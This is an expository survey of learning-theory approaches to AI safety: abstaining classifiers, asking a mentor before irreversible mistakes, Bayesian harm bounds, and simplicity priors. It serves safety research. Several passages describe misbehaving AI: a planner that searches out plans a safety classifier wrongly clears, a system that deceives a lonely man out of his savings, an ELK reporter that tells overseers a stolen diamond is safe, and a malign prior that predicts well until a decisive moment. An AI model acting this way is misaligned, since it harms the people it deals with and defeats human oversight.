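The learner needs to see the unlabelled cases before choosing S. If S is fixed in advance, an adversary who finds one accepted case that h gets wrong can submit it repeatedly until nearly every answer is wrong. In the heating system example, if the owner has so far called every temperature uncomfortable, the comfortable interval must lie in a gap between two labelled temperatures, or beyond the outermost ones. Requiring unanimity would mean abstaining on every new temperature, even ordinary ones. A system that sees the whole batch can instead abstain in any gap that contains more than k new cases and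 answer "uncomfortable" everywhere else. It makes at most k errors, because the comfortable interval lies in a single gap.

This approach needs many labels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with n labelled cases and a class of VC dimension d, the rates of error and needless rejection both fall to about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that for some classes no learner does better, even with unlimited unlabelled cases. Halving both rates therefore takes about four times as many labels. When training and use have the same distribution, the error rate is about d/n, so halving it takes only about twice as many. The rate is slower here because reducing errors increases needless rejections. An error rate of about ε comes with a needless rejection rate of about d/(nε), and the two are equal at √(d/n).

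A variant of the theorem covers an adversary who sees h and the training data before replacing any or all of the new cases. With d = 10, δ = 0.001, a million training cases and a million new ones, it bounds the error rate at about 2 per cent, which allows up to about 20,000 wrong answers. If a planner supplies the million new cases as plans and then picks the accepted plan it rates highest, that plan may be one of the 20,000. The learner also has to see a large batch before it answers, which is possible when moderating images overnight but not when a plan needs a decision now.

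### Rejecting the whole batch

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the rule in H with the fewest errors on a set of labelled cases, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) allows a cruder response, in which the learner looks at the unlabelled batch and accepts or rejects all of it. With high probability, the learner must accept if the training and new distributions are the same, and its error on the new distribution must be at most ε if it accepts. For some classes, this permits fast algorithms when the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve.

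Any PQ learner can also do this, for instance by rejecting the batch whenever it would reject more than a small share of the cases. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that, conversely, a batch learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into a PQ learner with a reasonable amount of computation.

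If the batch learner accepts, its rule is good on the new cases and no individual rejections are necessary. If it rejects, it has distinguished m new cases from m training cases, for some number m. When the training cases are swapped for new ones one at a time, the learner's behaviour changes between the first batch and the last, so at least one swap must account for 1/m or more of the change. That swap gives a weak test for whether a single case is new. Klivans and colleagues combine many such tests to divide the cases into regions. They use the batch learner's rule in regions where the learner accepts, and abstain in regions that consist almost entirely of new cases. Regions that consist almost entirely of training cases have little effect on the error in use, so any label will do there.

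The equivalence also means that the cruder response is no easier in general. For *halfspaces*, rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, a fast batch learner that works for every training distribution would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Klivans and colleagues show that there is a fast PQ learner for halfspaces if the learner can request labels for cases it chooses before it sees the new batch. With either kind of rejection, a learner can satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong about a single manipulative plan in a large batch.

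### Unusual cases mixed into an ordinary stream

A deployed system usually receives its cases one at a time. Goel and colleagues modeled this setting in 2023. Out of T cases, some are *clean*, meaning independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an adversary injects the rest. The adversary may inject any cases, and as many as it likes, but the correct labels always follow the intended concept. The learner is not told which cases are injected. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the case was clean.

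If the learner knows the clean distribution, VC dimension d is enough for a strong guarantee. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, measure how much the version space V leaves open. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V can still label k fresh clean cases in every possible way, and let

Θ(V) = ρ_0(V) + βρ_1(V) + β²ρ_2(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V),

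where β is a number that the designers choose. For each case, the learner works out what Θ would become under either label. If both values are above three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger value.

When an answer is wrong, the true label is the one with the smaller value, so Θ falls to at most three quarters of what it was. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, and it stays at 1 or above because the intended concept is never eliminated. The number of mistakes is therefore at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3), whatever the adversary does. An abstention requires a case that leaves an unusual amount open under both labels. The weights in Θ are such that a clean case does this with probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of needless abstentions is at most 2T/β. For d = 10 and a million cases, the two bounds are:

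| β | Mistakes, at most | Expected needless abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 160 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 720 | 0.002 |

If the learner has to answer every time, an adversary can force endless mistakes about a simple threshold on a pressure score. Here the learner can abstain, and with d = 1 and β equal to a million, the adversary can force at most 48 mistakes.

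Designers rarely know the clean distribution, and not knowing it leads to more errors. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, with mistakes and needless abstentions each growing at most roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible tradeoff against an adversary who fixes the injected cases in advance. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, the learner can keep mistakes to T^α and needless abstentions to dT^(1−α), up to constant factors, and for some classes no learner can do better. The best balance gives a total of about √(dT), or roughly 3,200 for d = 10 and a million cases.

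The proof that no learner can do better uses a sequence of many stretches, each with its own unsettled cases. One stretch, chosen at random, is the clean data. Because all the stretches look alike, a learner that abstains on unsettled cases also abstains in the clean stretch, while one that answers them makes mistakes in all the others.

### When one mistake is enough

480 mistakes in a million plans is a rate below one in 2,000, which would be excellent for a spam filter, but a planner that searches for wrongly cleared plans is in effect the adversary. All 480 could be plans like the messages to the lonely man, or one could be a plan that nobody can undo. As with the halving algorithm, the bound holds only if somebody corrects the system after every mistake, which may no longer be possible after an irreversible plan.

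The designers also cannot remove the problem by choosing β. In the table, when the bound on mistakes has fallen to 38, the bound on abstentions has reached the total number of cases, so it guarantees nothing. For some classes, such as a base rule with single exceptions, any learner that must never err has to abstain on every new plan. Avoiding only the irreversible mistakes may be easier, and one line of research lets the learner ask a mentor before it risks one.

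Abstentions on injected cases carry no penalty in the model, which suits a system that can fall back on a safe default. Yu and Blanchard mention cautious content moderation and human review of medical diagnoses. If a planner keeps proposing strange plans, however, people have to review them. A learner could abstain on half a million strange plans, and so require half a million reviews, without any penalty.

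### When the assumptions fail

If H lacks the intended concept, all the hypotheses in the version space can agree on a wrong answer. For example, the system that represents plans only by physical movements classifies deceitful messages without abstaining. It can detect the problem if the engineers happen to give different labels to an honest and a deceitful message with the same keystrokes, because then no hypothesis fits and the version space is empty. If the training data contain no deceit, nothing reveals that the concept is missing. Even when H contains the intended concept, real systems need a substitute for the version space, and ensembles of neural networks, a common choice, can abstain on the wrong cases.

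Weaker versions of the guarantees still hold. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the case where some rule in H has error at most η in both training and use. No learner can then guarantee that errors and needless rejections will total less than the order of √η. If the best rule is wrong 1 per cent of the time, that total can be on the order of 10 per cent. Taylor and colleagues describe an extension of KWIK learning to classes that don't contain the intended concept, but even for linear rules the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features.

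Wrong labels cause a similar problem. If a reviewer approves one manipulative plan because its explanation misled her, the unanimity rule permanently discards the intended concept. Li and colleagues handle random errors by asking for each label repeatedly and averaging the answers, but this does not help when the same explanation misleads every reviewer.

Goldwasser and colleagues also require the concept to stay fixed. They defend this for detecting illegal images because American law judges the image alone, but they note that it fails if the law changes. The requirement is harder to defend for manipulation, because no statute settles what counts as manipulation and people's views may shift as they argue about new cases.

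A very large H is more likely to contain the intended concept. But if it also contains nearly every alternative, the rules that fit the data will seldom all agree on a new case, and the system will refer almost every unfamiliar plan to a person. To answer more often without narrowing H, the system has to treat some of those rules as more credible than others.

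## Asking for help before irreversible mistakes

If a system talks a lonely man out of his savings, making correct decisions afterwards does not restore them. A system therefore needs to avoid such disasters at every step. If it does so with probability 0.9999 at each step, its chance of avoiding disaster throughout 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, engineers must reduce the risk at each step to about one in a million.

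Most theory about learning while acting has a weaker goal, which is for the average regret per step to approach zero. *Regret* is the gap between an agent's results and those of a reference policy. An agent that makes √T mistakes in T steps meets this goal, even though it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps. Many algorithms also meet it by trying every action to see what works, which can cause permanent harm when some actions are irreversible.

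Designers cannot expect certainty, however, that a learner will avoid irreversible mistakes. The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, by the AI researcher Michael Cohen, describes a machine that correctly learns human values from what it observes. Some sequence of observations would lead it to conclude that everyone was better off dead, and cosmic rays could flip bits in its memory so that it records this sequence. This has a tiny but positive probability, so the probability that the machine stays safe for its whole lifetime is less than 1. It may still be *asymptotically* safe, meaning safe in the long run, because a competent learner can cope with a low average rate of flipped bits. Cohen was willing to accept the cosmic-ray risk, but asked whether designers could aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety. One commenter suggested bounds that hold with high probability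 by a given time.

A small total probability of catastrophe over a system's lifetime is a better goal than asymptotic safety alone, and several researchers have proved results of this kind. Asymptotic safety is a poor goal by itself because a system can have it and still cause a catastrophe in its first week.

### A mentor and a measure of similarity

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor. At each step t, the agent sees a situation x_t and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T steps. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action in x, and a_t for the action that the agent ends up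 taking, the *multiplicative regret* is

∏ μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, a_t).

If the mentor is always safe and the agent has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the regret is 0.63. The aim is for the regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of them.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It therefore needs some reason to apply the mentor's past advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numerical features and assume *local generalization*, which means that for some constant L, all situations x and x′ satisfy

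|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do here. If L is 0.01 and the distance is 0.1, copying adds at most one in 1,000 to the risk.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In the proof, they divide the range of a single feature into many short sections and choose which action is safe in each section independently. The wrong action is slightly risky in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the safe action can switch between neighbouring sections without violating local generalization.

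For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions to the mentor and L = 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action adds an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 80,000, while the mentor is perfectly safe.

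The agent can succeed if it also knows a *learnable* class of policies that contains the mentor's. If an adversary chooses the situations freely, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are *smooth*, meaning that at each step no kind of situation is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution. In both cases, regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

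1. Choose a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class, and give them equal weights.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Pick a policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor, follow the answer and record it. Otherwise take the proposed action.

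The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each mistake can add to the risk. If each of a hundred mistakes adds at most one in 100,000, together they add at most one in 1,000.

The finite set of policies can be enormous. For smooth situations, a VC dimension of 10 and an approximation error of 1 per cent, the paper's bound on the number of policies is about 10^36. Search pressure is also a difficulty, because a planner that takes the best of ten million random plans can make a rare kind of plan almost ten million times as common. If σ has to shrink by that factor, the bound on regret becomes ten million times larger.

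The guarantee also depends on the mentor. Regret is zero if the agent is as likely as the mentor to cause a catastrophe, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentors are reviewers who approve manipulative plans because of a misleading explanation. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

### Does local generalization hold for manipulation?

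Suppose the reviewers have approved an honest message telling the man that his sister thinks he should sell his flat. The system could now send the same words to another man whose sister doesn't think he should sell. If the features record only the wording, the distance between the two situations is zero. Local generalization then requires that sending the lie be exactly as safe as refusing, which is what the reviewers would do. Sending the lie is less safe, so the assumption fails for every value of L.

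Features that record what the sister thinks, what the sender knows and how much the man relies on the message would separate the two cases. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues defend the assumption this way in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). In their example, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L, but it must be able to measure the distance from the current situation to the nearest relevant earlier one.

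Some encoding plausibly satisfies local generalization for manipulation, but obtaining its distances is harder. A measure that puts the lie far from the honest message must already reflect that the sister's real opinion matters. It need not reflect which message is acceptable, because the reviewers can supply that. The assumption therefore requires the measure to be sensitive to everything that bears on manipulation, which is less than a full concept of manipulation. Engineers can test this sensitivity on pairs of messages they think of, but not on forms of manipulation that nobody has imagined.

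They could include many features to be safe, but the agent would then have to ask for help far more often. If ten questions cover the range of one feature, covering every combination of ten features takes ten billion questions.

### Longer consequences, and learning without a mentor

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. An agent that gets itself into a hopeless situation can then look as good as the mentor from that point on, because the mentor couldn't do any better there. The 2025 paper instead starts the agent and the mentor from the same place and compares them as each faces the results of its own actions. It proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that the agent needs help less and less often, even if the agent never returns to an earlier situation and some mistakes are permanent.

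Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It relies on exact distances, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one. The bounds on average regret and on the rate of asking for help can also shrink extremely slowly. If we ignore constants and logarithms, they shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. With ten features, halving them takes about four million times as many steps.

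A mentor may not be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that either does nothing, for a reward of zero, or follows an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They assume that the policy does well in a familiar central situation and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. Mistakes near the centre are therefore small, and the agent can learn from them. It acts only within a trusted region, and stops acting where its observations show the policy does harm. If situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret approaches zero.

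If every situation is far from the centre, no algorithm can guarantee this. Suppose there are T steps, each at distance T from the centre. In one world the policy earns 1 at every step, and in another it loses LT − 1 at every step. An agent that never acts gives up a total reward of T in the first world, and an agent that acts even once loses about LT in the second.

In the running example, the system could learn from recipients' mild resentment of slightly pushy messages. This works only if harm increases gradually and the system can observe it. The system may miss harm caused by deception, because someone who has been successfully deceived may report that he is satisfied.

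### Listening to the most worried plausible theory

Bayesian methods use a prior in place of distances. Designers give each theory of the world an initial weight, and observations shift weight towards the theories that predicted them best. The crucial assumption is that the true theory is among the candidates and starts with a non-negligible weight.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the approach with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members see no risk in sending the manipulative messages, while the tenth, who is right, puts the probability of harm at 90 per cent. The average estimate is 9 per cent, so a system that blocks plans above 10 per cent would send the messages. If it used the highest estimate instead,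 it would block them, because the highest estimate can never be below the correct member's.

In a large set of theories, however, at least one will predict harm from almost anything. Bengio and colleagues use only the plausible ones. They rank the theories by current weight and keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns is then at least as high as the true probability, at every step and for every plan.

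The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, which does not rise on average because the data come from the true theory. If this reciprocal were the price of a share and had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, someone could make an expected profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. This is impossible when the price does not rise on average, so the true theory's weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δp, where p is its starting weight.

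The bound doesn't require i.i.d. data, and it applies to novel edge cases. If a theory with the intended concept of forcing and a theory with the physical-force rule make the same predictions about everything observed so far, the data leave the ratio of their weights unchanged. If the first theory is in the set, it can block the manipulative messages even though no observation has favoured it over the second. The bound covers every plan at once, so a planner cannot get around it by searching harder, provided the system computes the bound exactly. But small risks still accumulate. If every action has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of harm within 25 steps is about 93 per cent.

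The same reasoning applies to tampering with records. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when someone records it. They agree as long as the records are accurate, so both can remain in the set. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the system has a reason to avoid tampering even once.

The main drawback is excessive caution. If p is one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, α must be below one in 100 million, and a theory with a tiny share of the weight may block a plan. The set can also include theories on which honest advice counts as forcing.

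Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a single reward is too high. The agent considered 1,024 theories of how the rewards depend on each arm's features. With a small α, the safeguard prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the safeguard rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore does not show that a designer can easily get both safety and usefulness from the bound, even when the set of theories is small and contains the true one.

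This method doesn't need a mentor, but it needs data that bear on harm. While the system is running, it also has to compute the weights and find the plausible theory that predicts the highest probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues list both computations as open problems and suggest training neural networks to approximate them. But an approximation can have errors, and an agent that proposes actions may learn to exploit them, which brings back search pressure.

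### Pessimistic agents and cautious imitators

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help limit excessive caution. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already combined a mentor with a pessimistic agent. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It consults the mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

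Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened and that a program within a given computational limit could recognise. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, and nobody has to define E. The proof uses a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model fits the observations as well as the true one does. If β is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, so any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor.

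If deceiving people out of their savings is such an event, the agent will probably never be the first to do it. But the theorem also covers harmless events, so a very pessimistic agent avoids those too until the mentor has introduced them. The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million and the zero-reward model is a thousand times less probable, the theorem guarantees 99 per cent safety only if β leaves out no more than one part in 10^11 of the weight.

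The mentor's policy must belong to a known countable class, and preventing E altogether also requires that the mentor never cause it. The mentor does not have to be especially skilled, because the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), which describes an earlier learner of this kind, suggests that the mentor could even be an existing artificial agent that people trust to be safe. But Cohen and Hutter concede that their own agent is computationally feasible only with very simple model classes. Their performance result is also asymptotic, so it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to become useful.

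*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies pessimism to copying a demonstrator. The learner keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Suppose one model assigns a 60 per cent chance to the demonstrator explaining an offer, 40 per cent to waiting and zero to misleading the man, while another assigns 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The learner then explains 50 per cent of the time, waits 30 per cent of the time, never misleads him, and asks the demonstrator in the remaining 20 per cent of cases.

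They tried this on a simulated travel agency whose three clients leave if its restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner began with about half a million models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

The paper proves that the learner asks for help less and less often, and that events which are sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the learner. If the demonstrator would never do something, the learner has zero probability of doing it, as long as the true model stays in the set. For events that are merely very unlikely, the bound on the learner's probability is extremely weak. With two actions, 100 steps, α = 0.05 and a prior weight of one half on the true model, it guarantees nothing unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^−923.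 The theorem shows such a guarantee is possible in principle, but it does not usefully protect against rare accidents.

The learner assumes nothing about the environment's structure, but the demonstrator's policy must be in the class of policies it considers. If that class contains only programs that run in linear time, the method is computable, but not necessarily practical. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many real settings no computational model will match the demonstrator exactly. They also have no general advice on estimating the true model's prior weight, which designers need in order to choose α.

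All the Bayesian guarantees have this weakness, and no test before deployment can remove it. As with the unanimity rule, the theories can all give the same wrong answer if none of them represents deceit. If one theory does represent deceit but starts with too little weight, the system may ignore that theory when it matters. Designers can include far more theories, but the weights have to add up to one, so the designers still need a reason to expect the true theory to get a reasonable share.

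## Assuming the intended concept is the simplest that fits

One way to rank the rules that fit the data is by length. "Forcing means force, threats or deceit" is shorter than the same rule with "except for plan 4,817" added. The post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, which posed the problem of single exceptions, suggested that a learner might therefore prefer the rule without the exception, but left open whether this would work.

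This approach assumes that the intended concept is shorter, in some fixed description language, than any other rule that fits the data. It also assumes that the learner picks the shortest rule that fits, or one close to it. The second assumption is needed because a short intended concept doesn't help if the learner ignores length. Without the first, a preference for short rules can lead the learner away from the intended concept.

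### What the Occam bound proves

Let ℓ(h) be the number of bits in the description of a rule h. If no rule's description is the beginning of another's, the values of 2^(−ℓ(h)) for all rules add up to at most 1. This limits how many rules can have short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer.

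The *Occam bound* rests on the same idea as Zhu and colleagues' guarantees for language models: rules with shorter descriptions get larger shares of the permitted failure probability δ. If each rule h gets the share 2^(−ℓ(h))δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ over n i.i.d. examples, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ sample error + √((ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The penalty for each rule depends only on that rule's own length, so Wilson (2025) concludes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that designers should keep a large hypothesis class and add a preference for simple members. He calls this preference a *soft inductive bias*. He fitted curves with degree-15 polynomials, penalising higher powers more heavily. On three problems and with every amount of data he tried, these polynomials did at least as well as both degree-2 polynomials and unpenalised degree-15 polynomials.

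The bound does not show that the truth is simple. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) states that the theorem assumes no relationship between the weights and the distribution of cases. The bound would be equally valid if people chose in advance a contrived language with a one-bit name for "forcing, unless by text".

Like the other i.i.d. bounds, this one covers only familiar cases. To conclude anything about novel ones, engineers have to treat 2^(−ℓ(h)) as the probability that h is the intended concept. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that a Bayesian prior of this kind needs no assumption about the distribution of cases but requires a numerical weight for every hypothesis.

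### One exception among a billion plans

Suppose there are 2^30 possible plans, about a billion, and a rule h fits all the labels. A rival rule agrees with h except on one plan that nobody has labelled. Describing the rival takes 10 extra bits to say that there is an exception and 30 to say which plan it is, so its weight is 2^(−40) times that of h. Both rules fit the labels equally well, so the data leave this ratio unchanged.

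The probability that a given ordinary plan is an exception is therefore about one in a trillion. If a system acts on a million ordinary plans, the probability that it meets at least one exception is about one in a million.

But there are 2^30 such rivals, and their combined weight is 2^30 × 2^(−40) = 2^(−10) times that of h, so the odds that an exception exists somewhere are about one in a thousand. A planner that examines every plan, and gains by using a wrongly cleared one, exposes people to this larger risk, which is about a billion times the risk for a single ordinary plan.

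The calculation also assumes that every plan takes 30 bits to name, as if plans could be identified only by serial number. Some plans have much shorter descriptions, such as "the plan that does nothing". If a plan takes 5 bits to name, an exception for it takes 15 bits to describe, and the odds of that exception are about one in 33,000. The plan that a planner selects may also have a short description, such as "the plan that raises the most money".

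An exception can also cover a whole kind of plan. The exception "when the plan uses only text" might take 20 bits to describe and reverse the classification of millions of plans. The prior therefore protects well against arbitrary exceptions at ordinary plans, but less well against exceptions that are easy to describe or that a planner searches for.

Asking people about the easily described plans helps somewhat. At most 1,024 plans have names of 10 bits or fewer. Once people have labelled all of them, any remaining single-plan exception takes at least 21 bits to specify. But the combined weight of the remaining exceptions can still be close to 2^(−10).

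All these odds are only as reliable as the prior. Ordinary rules about consent have many exceptions, such as those for children, emergencies, jokes and earlier promises. If exceptions are common in value-laden concepts, 10 bits is too large a penalty for each one, and every bit removed from the penalty doubles the odds in favor of an exception.

### Short in which language?

A rule's length depends on the language used to describe it. The *Solomonoff prior* uses a very general language, that of programs for a universal computer, and gives each program a weight of 2^(−length). Its defenders cite the *invariance theorem*, under which switching to another universal language changes a rule's length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

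Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates the theorem with an invented language, python^10, in which programmers must type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times. A long program need not be ten times longer than its Python version, because a programmer can put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a short command to run it.

The constant can still decide which concept a learner picks. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that the difference per symbol between two fixed languages vanishes as the sequences they describe get longer, but that for a fixed sequence, the languages can be chosen to make the difference as large as one likes. "Forcing" is one fixed concept, so the second case applies, and a 50-bit difference between languages is enough to reverse a 40-bit preference for the base rule.

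Defenders also reply that Solomonoff priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, and that the prior has computable approximations even though it can't be computed exactly. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict because the computable approximations do not always converge. Even guaranteed convergence would help little with manipulation by text if the data contain no examples of such manipulation.

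A more promising reply is to choose the language deliberately. People have short words for distinctions they often need, so a learner trained on a great deal of human writing may express "manipulation" briefly. The engineers would then have to show that this learner can describe the intended concept more briefly than its rivals.

### When an unintended rule is shorter

Suppose the physical-force rule takes 120 bits and the intended concept takes 300. If the training data contain no manipulation, the learner picks the physical-force rule however many examples it sees. If the data include manipulative plans that people have labeled as forcing, the physical-force rule needs a 40-bit exception for each. Five exceptions bring it to 320 bits, which makes the intended concept shorter. But a third rule, such as "physical force, or any message about money", might cover the same five plans in fewer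 than 300 bits.

The case is harder when the shorter rule predicts what the people who label the data will say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. People train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can label only the cases they understand.

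Two reporters give the right answer in all of those cases. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. If a robber steals the diamond and makes the camera keep showing it, the translator reports the theft and the simulator says the diamond is safe. For forcing, the simulator would flag a plan only if a reviewer would object to it, so it would miss any manipulation that the reviewer fails to notice.

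The translator may get longer as the predictor becomes more elaborate, because it has to find the relevant facts within the predictor. The simulator needs a whole model of human beliefs and inference, but that model has the same length whatever predictor the engineers use. The translator could therefore end up longer than the simulator. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, even "how many people are in the room?" may need a long translation. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic, but think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

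*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains the worry that reasoning to an answer as a person would may be simpler than extracting it from the predictor. The simulator could therefore be learned without having any desire to please people. If people make mistakes in their labels, the simulator also fits those labels better than the translator does, which gives it an advantage even before length is considered.

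Christiano and colleagues considered penalising things other than length. Limiting computation might favour the translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator must run a model of a human for every question. This fails if the training questions are easy for that model. They also considered penalising reporters that rely on the final predicted video. But if a robber disables the camera first, a reporter can predict without the video that people will believe the diamond is safe, even before the predictor has computed whether the robber takes it.

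The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the video. These counterexamples show that a preference for short or fast reporters does not rule out a simulator, but they do not show that real training would produce one. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that a solution exists for the worst case.

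### Exceptions that cost nothing

In the single-exception calculation, changing one verdict adds 40 bits to the program because it has to specify the exception. Christiano argued in 2016 that some harmful exceptions might require no extra bits in the Solomonoff prior. Xu's essay sets out the argument in detail.

The prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program isn't penalised for simulating an entire universe. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules, takes very little code. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, along with a way to read output from it. If such beings discovered that someone elsewhere was using the prior for important decisions, they could make their universe's output match that person's observations to gain credibility, then give a false prediction when it matters.

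Xu argues that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the beings decide on it themselves. This is his reply to the objection that a program which predicts well and then switches must be longer than one that just predicts well. Their universe still has to compete with every other program that predicts equally well, but the thousand bytes it takes are only a small disadvantage, because he estimates that picking out an important decision takes about a million.

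In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that the beings would have to understand the prior well enough to control it while using less computation than the prior requires. One reply was that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth added that the argument also requires the beings to live in a simple universe with plenty of computing power and to care about influencing other universes. He found no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

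One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested limiting both the length and the running time of programs. The total prediction error would then be at most about the length of the best program within those limits. Another commenter pointed out that a program with its own aims could predict correctly until the decision that matters most and make its error there. The mistake bounds for online learning have the same weakness.

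No practical classifier uses the Solomonoff prior, so the argument is weak evidence about how such a classifier would learn "forcing". But it shows that a rule with a short description may not behave uniformly. If the rule works by running a process with its own aims, its output can change on an important case even though its description contains no exception for that case.

### What neural networks prefer

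Experimental evidence supports the second assumption, that learners prefer short concepts. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in which one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features in the test data left the network's score at a perfect 1.0, while scrambling only the simple one reduced it to 0.5, the level of guessing. Such a network would fail if the simple feature stopped being reliable in use, even if the complex ones still predicted the label.

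*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar result for small networks when a single straight boundary can separate the classes. Morwani, Batra and colleagues also trained a series of models, each on features that the earlier ones had not used. Combined, the models were much more robust to random noise. A system could use such a series to find cases where simple and complex rules disagree, and abstain on them.

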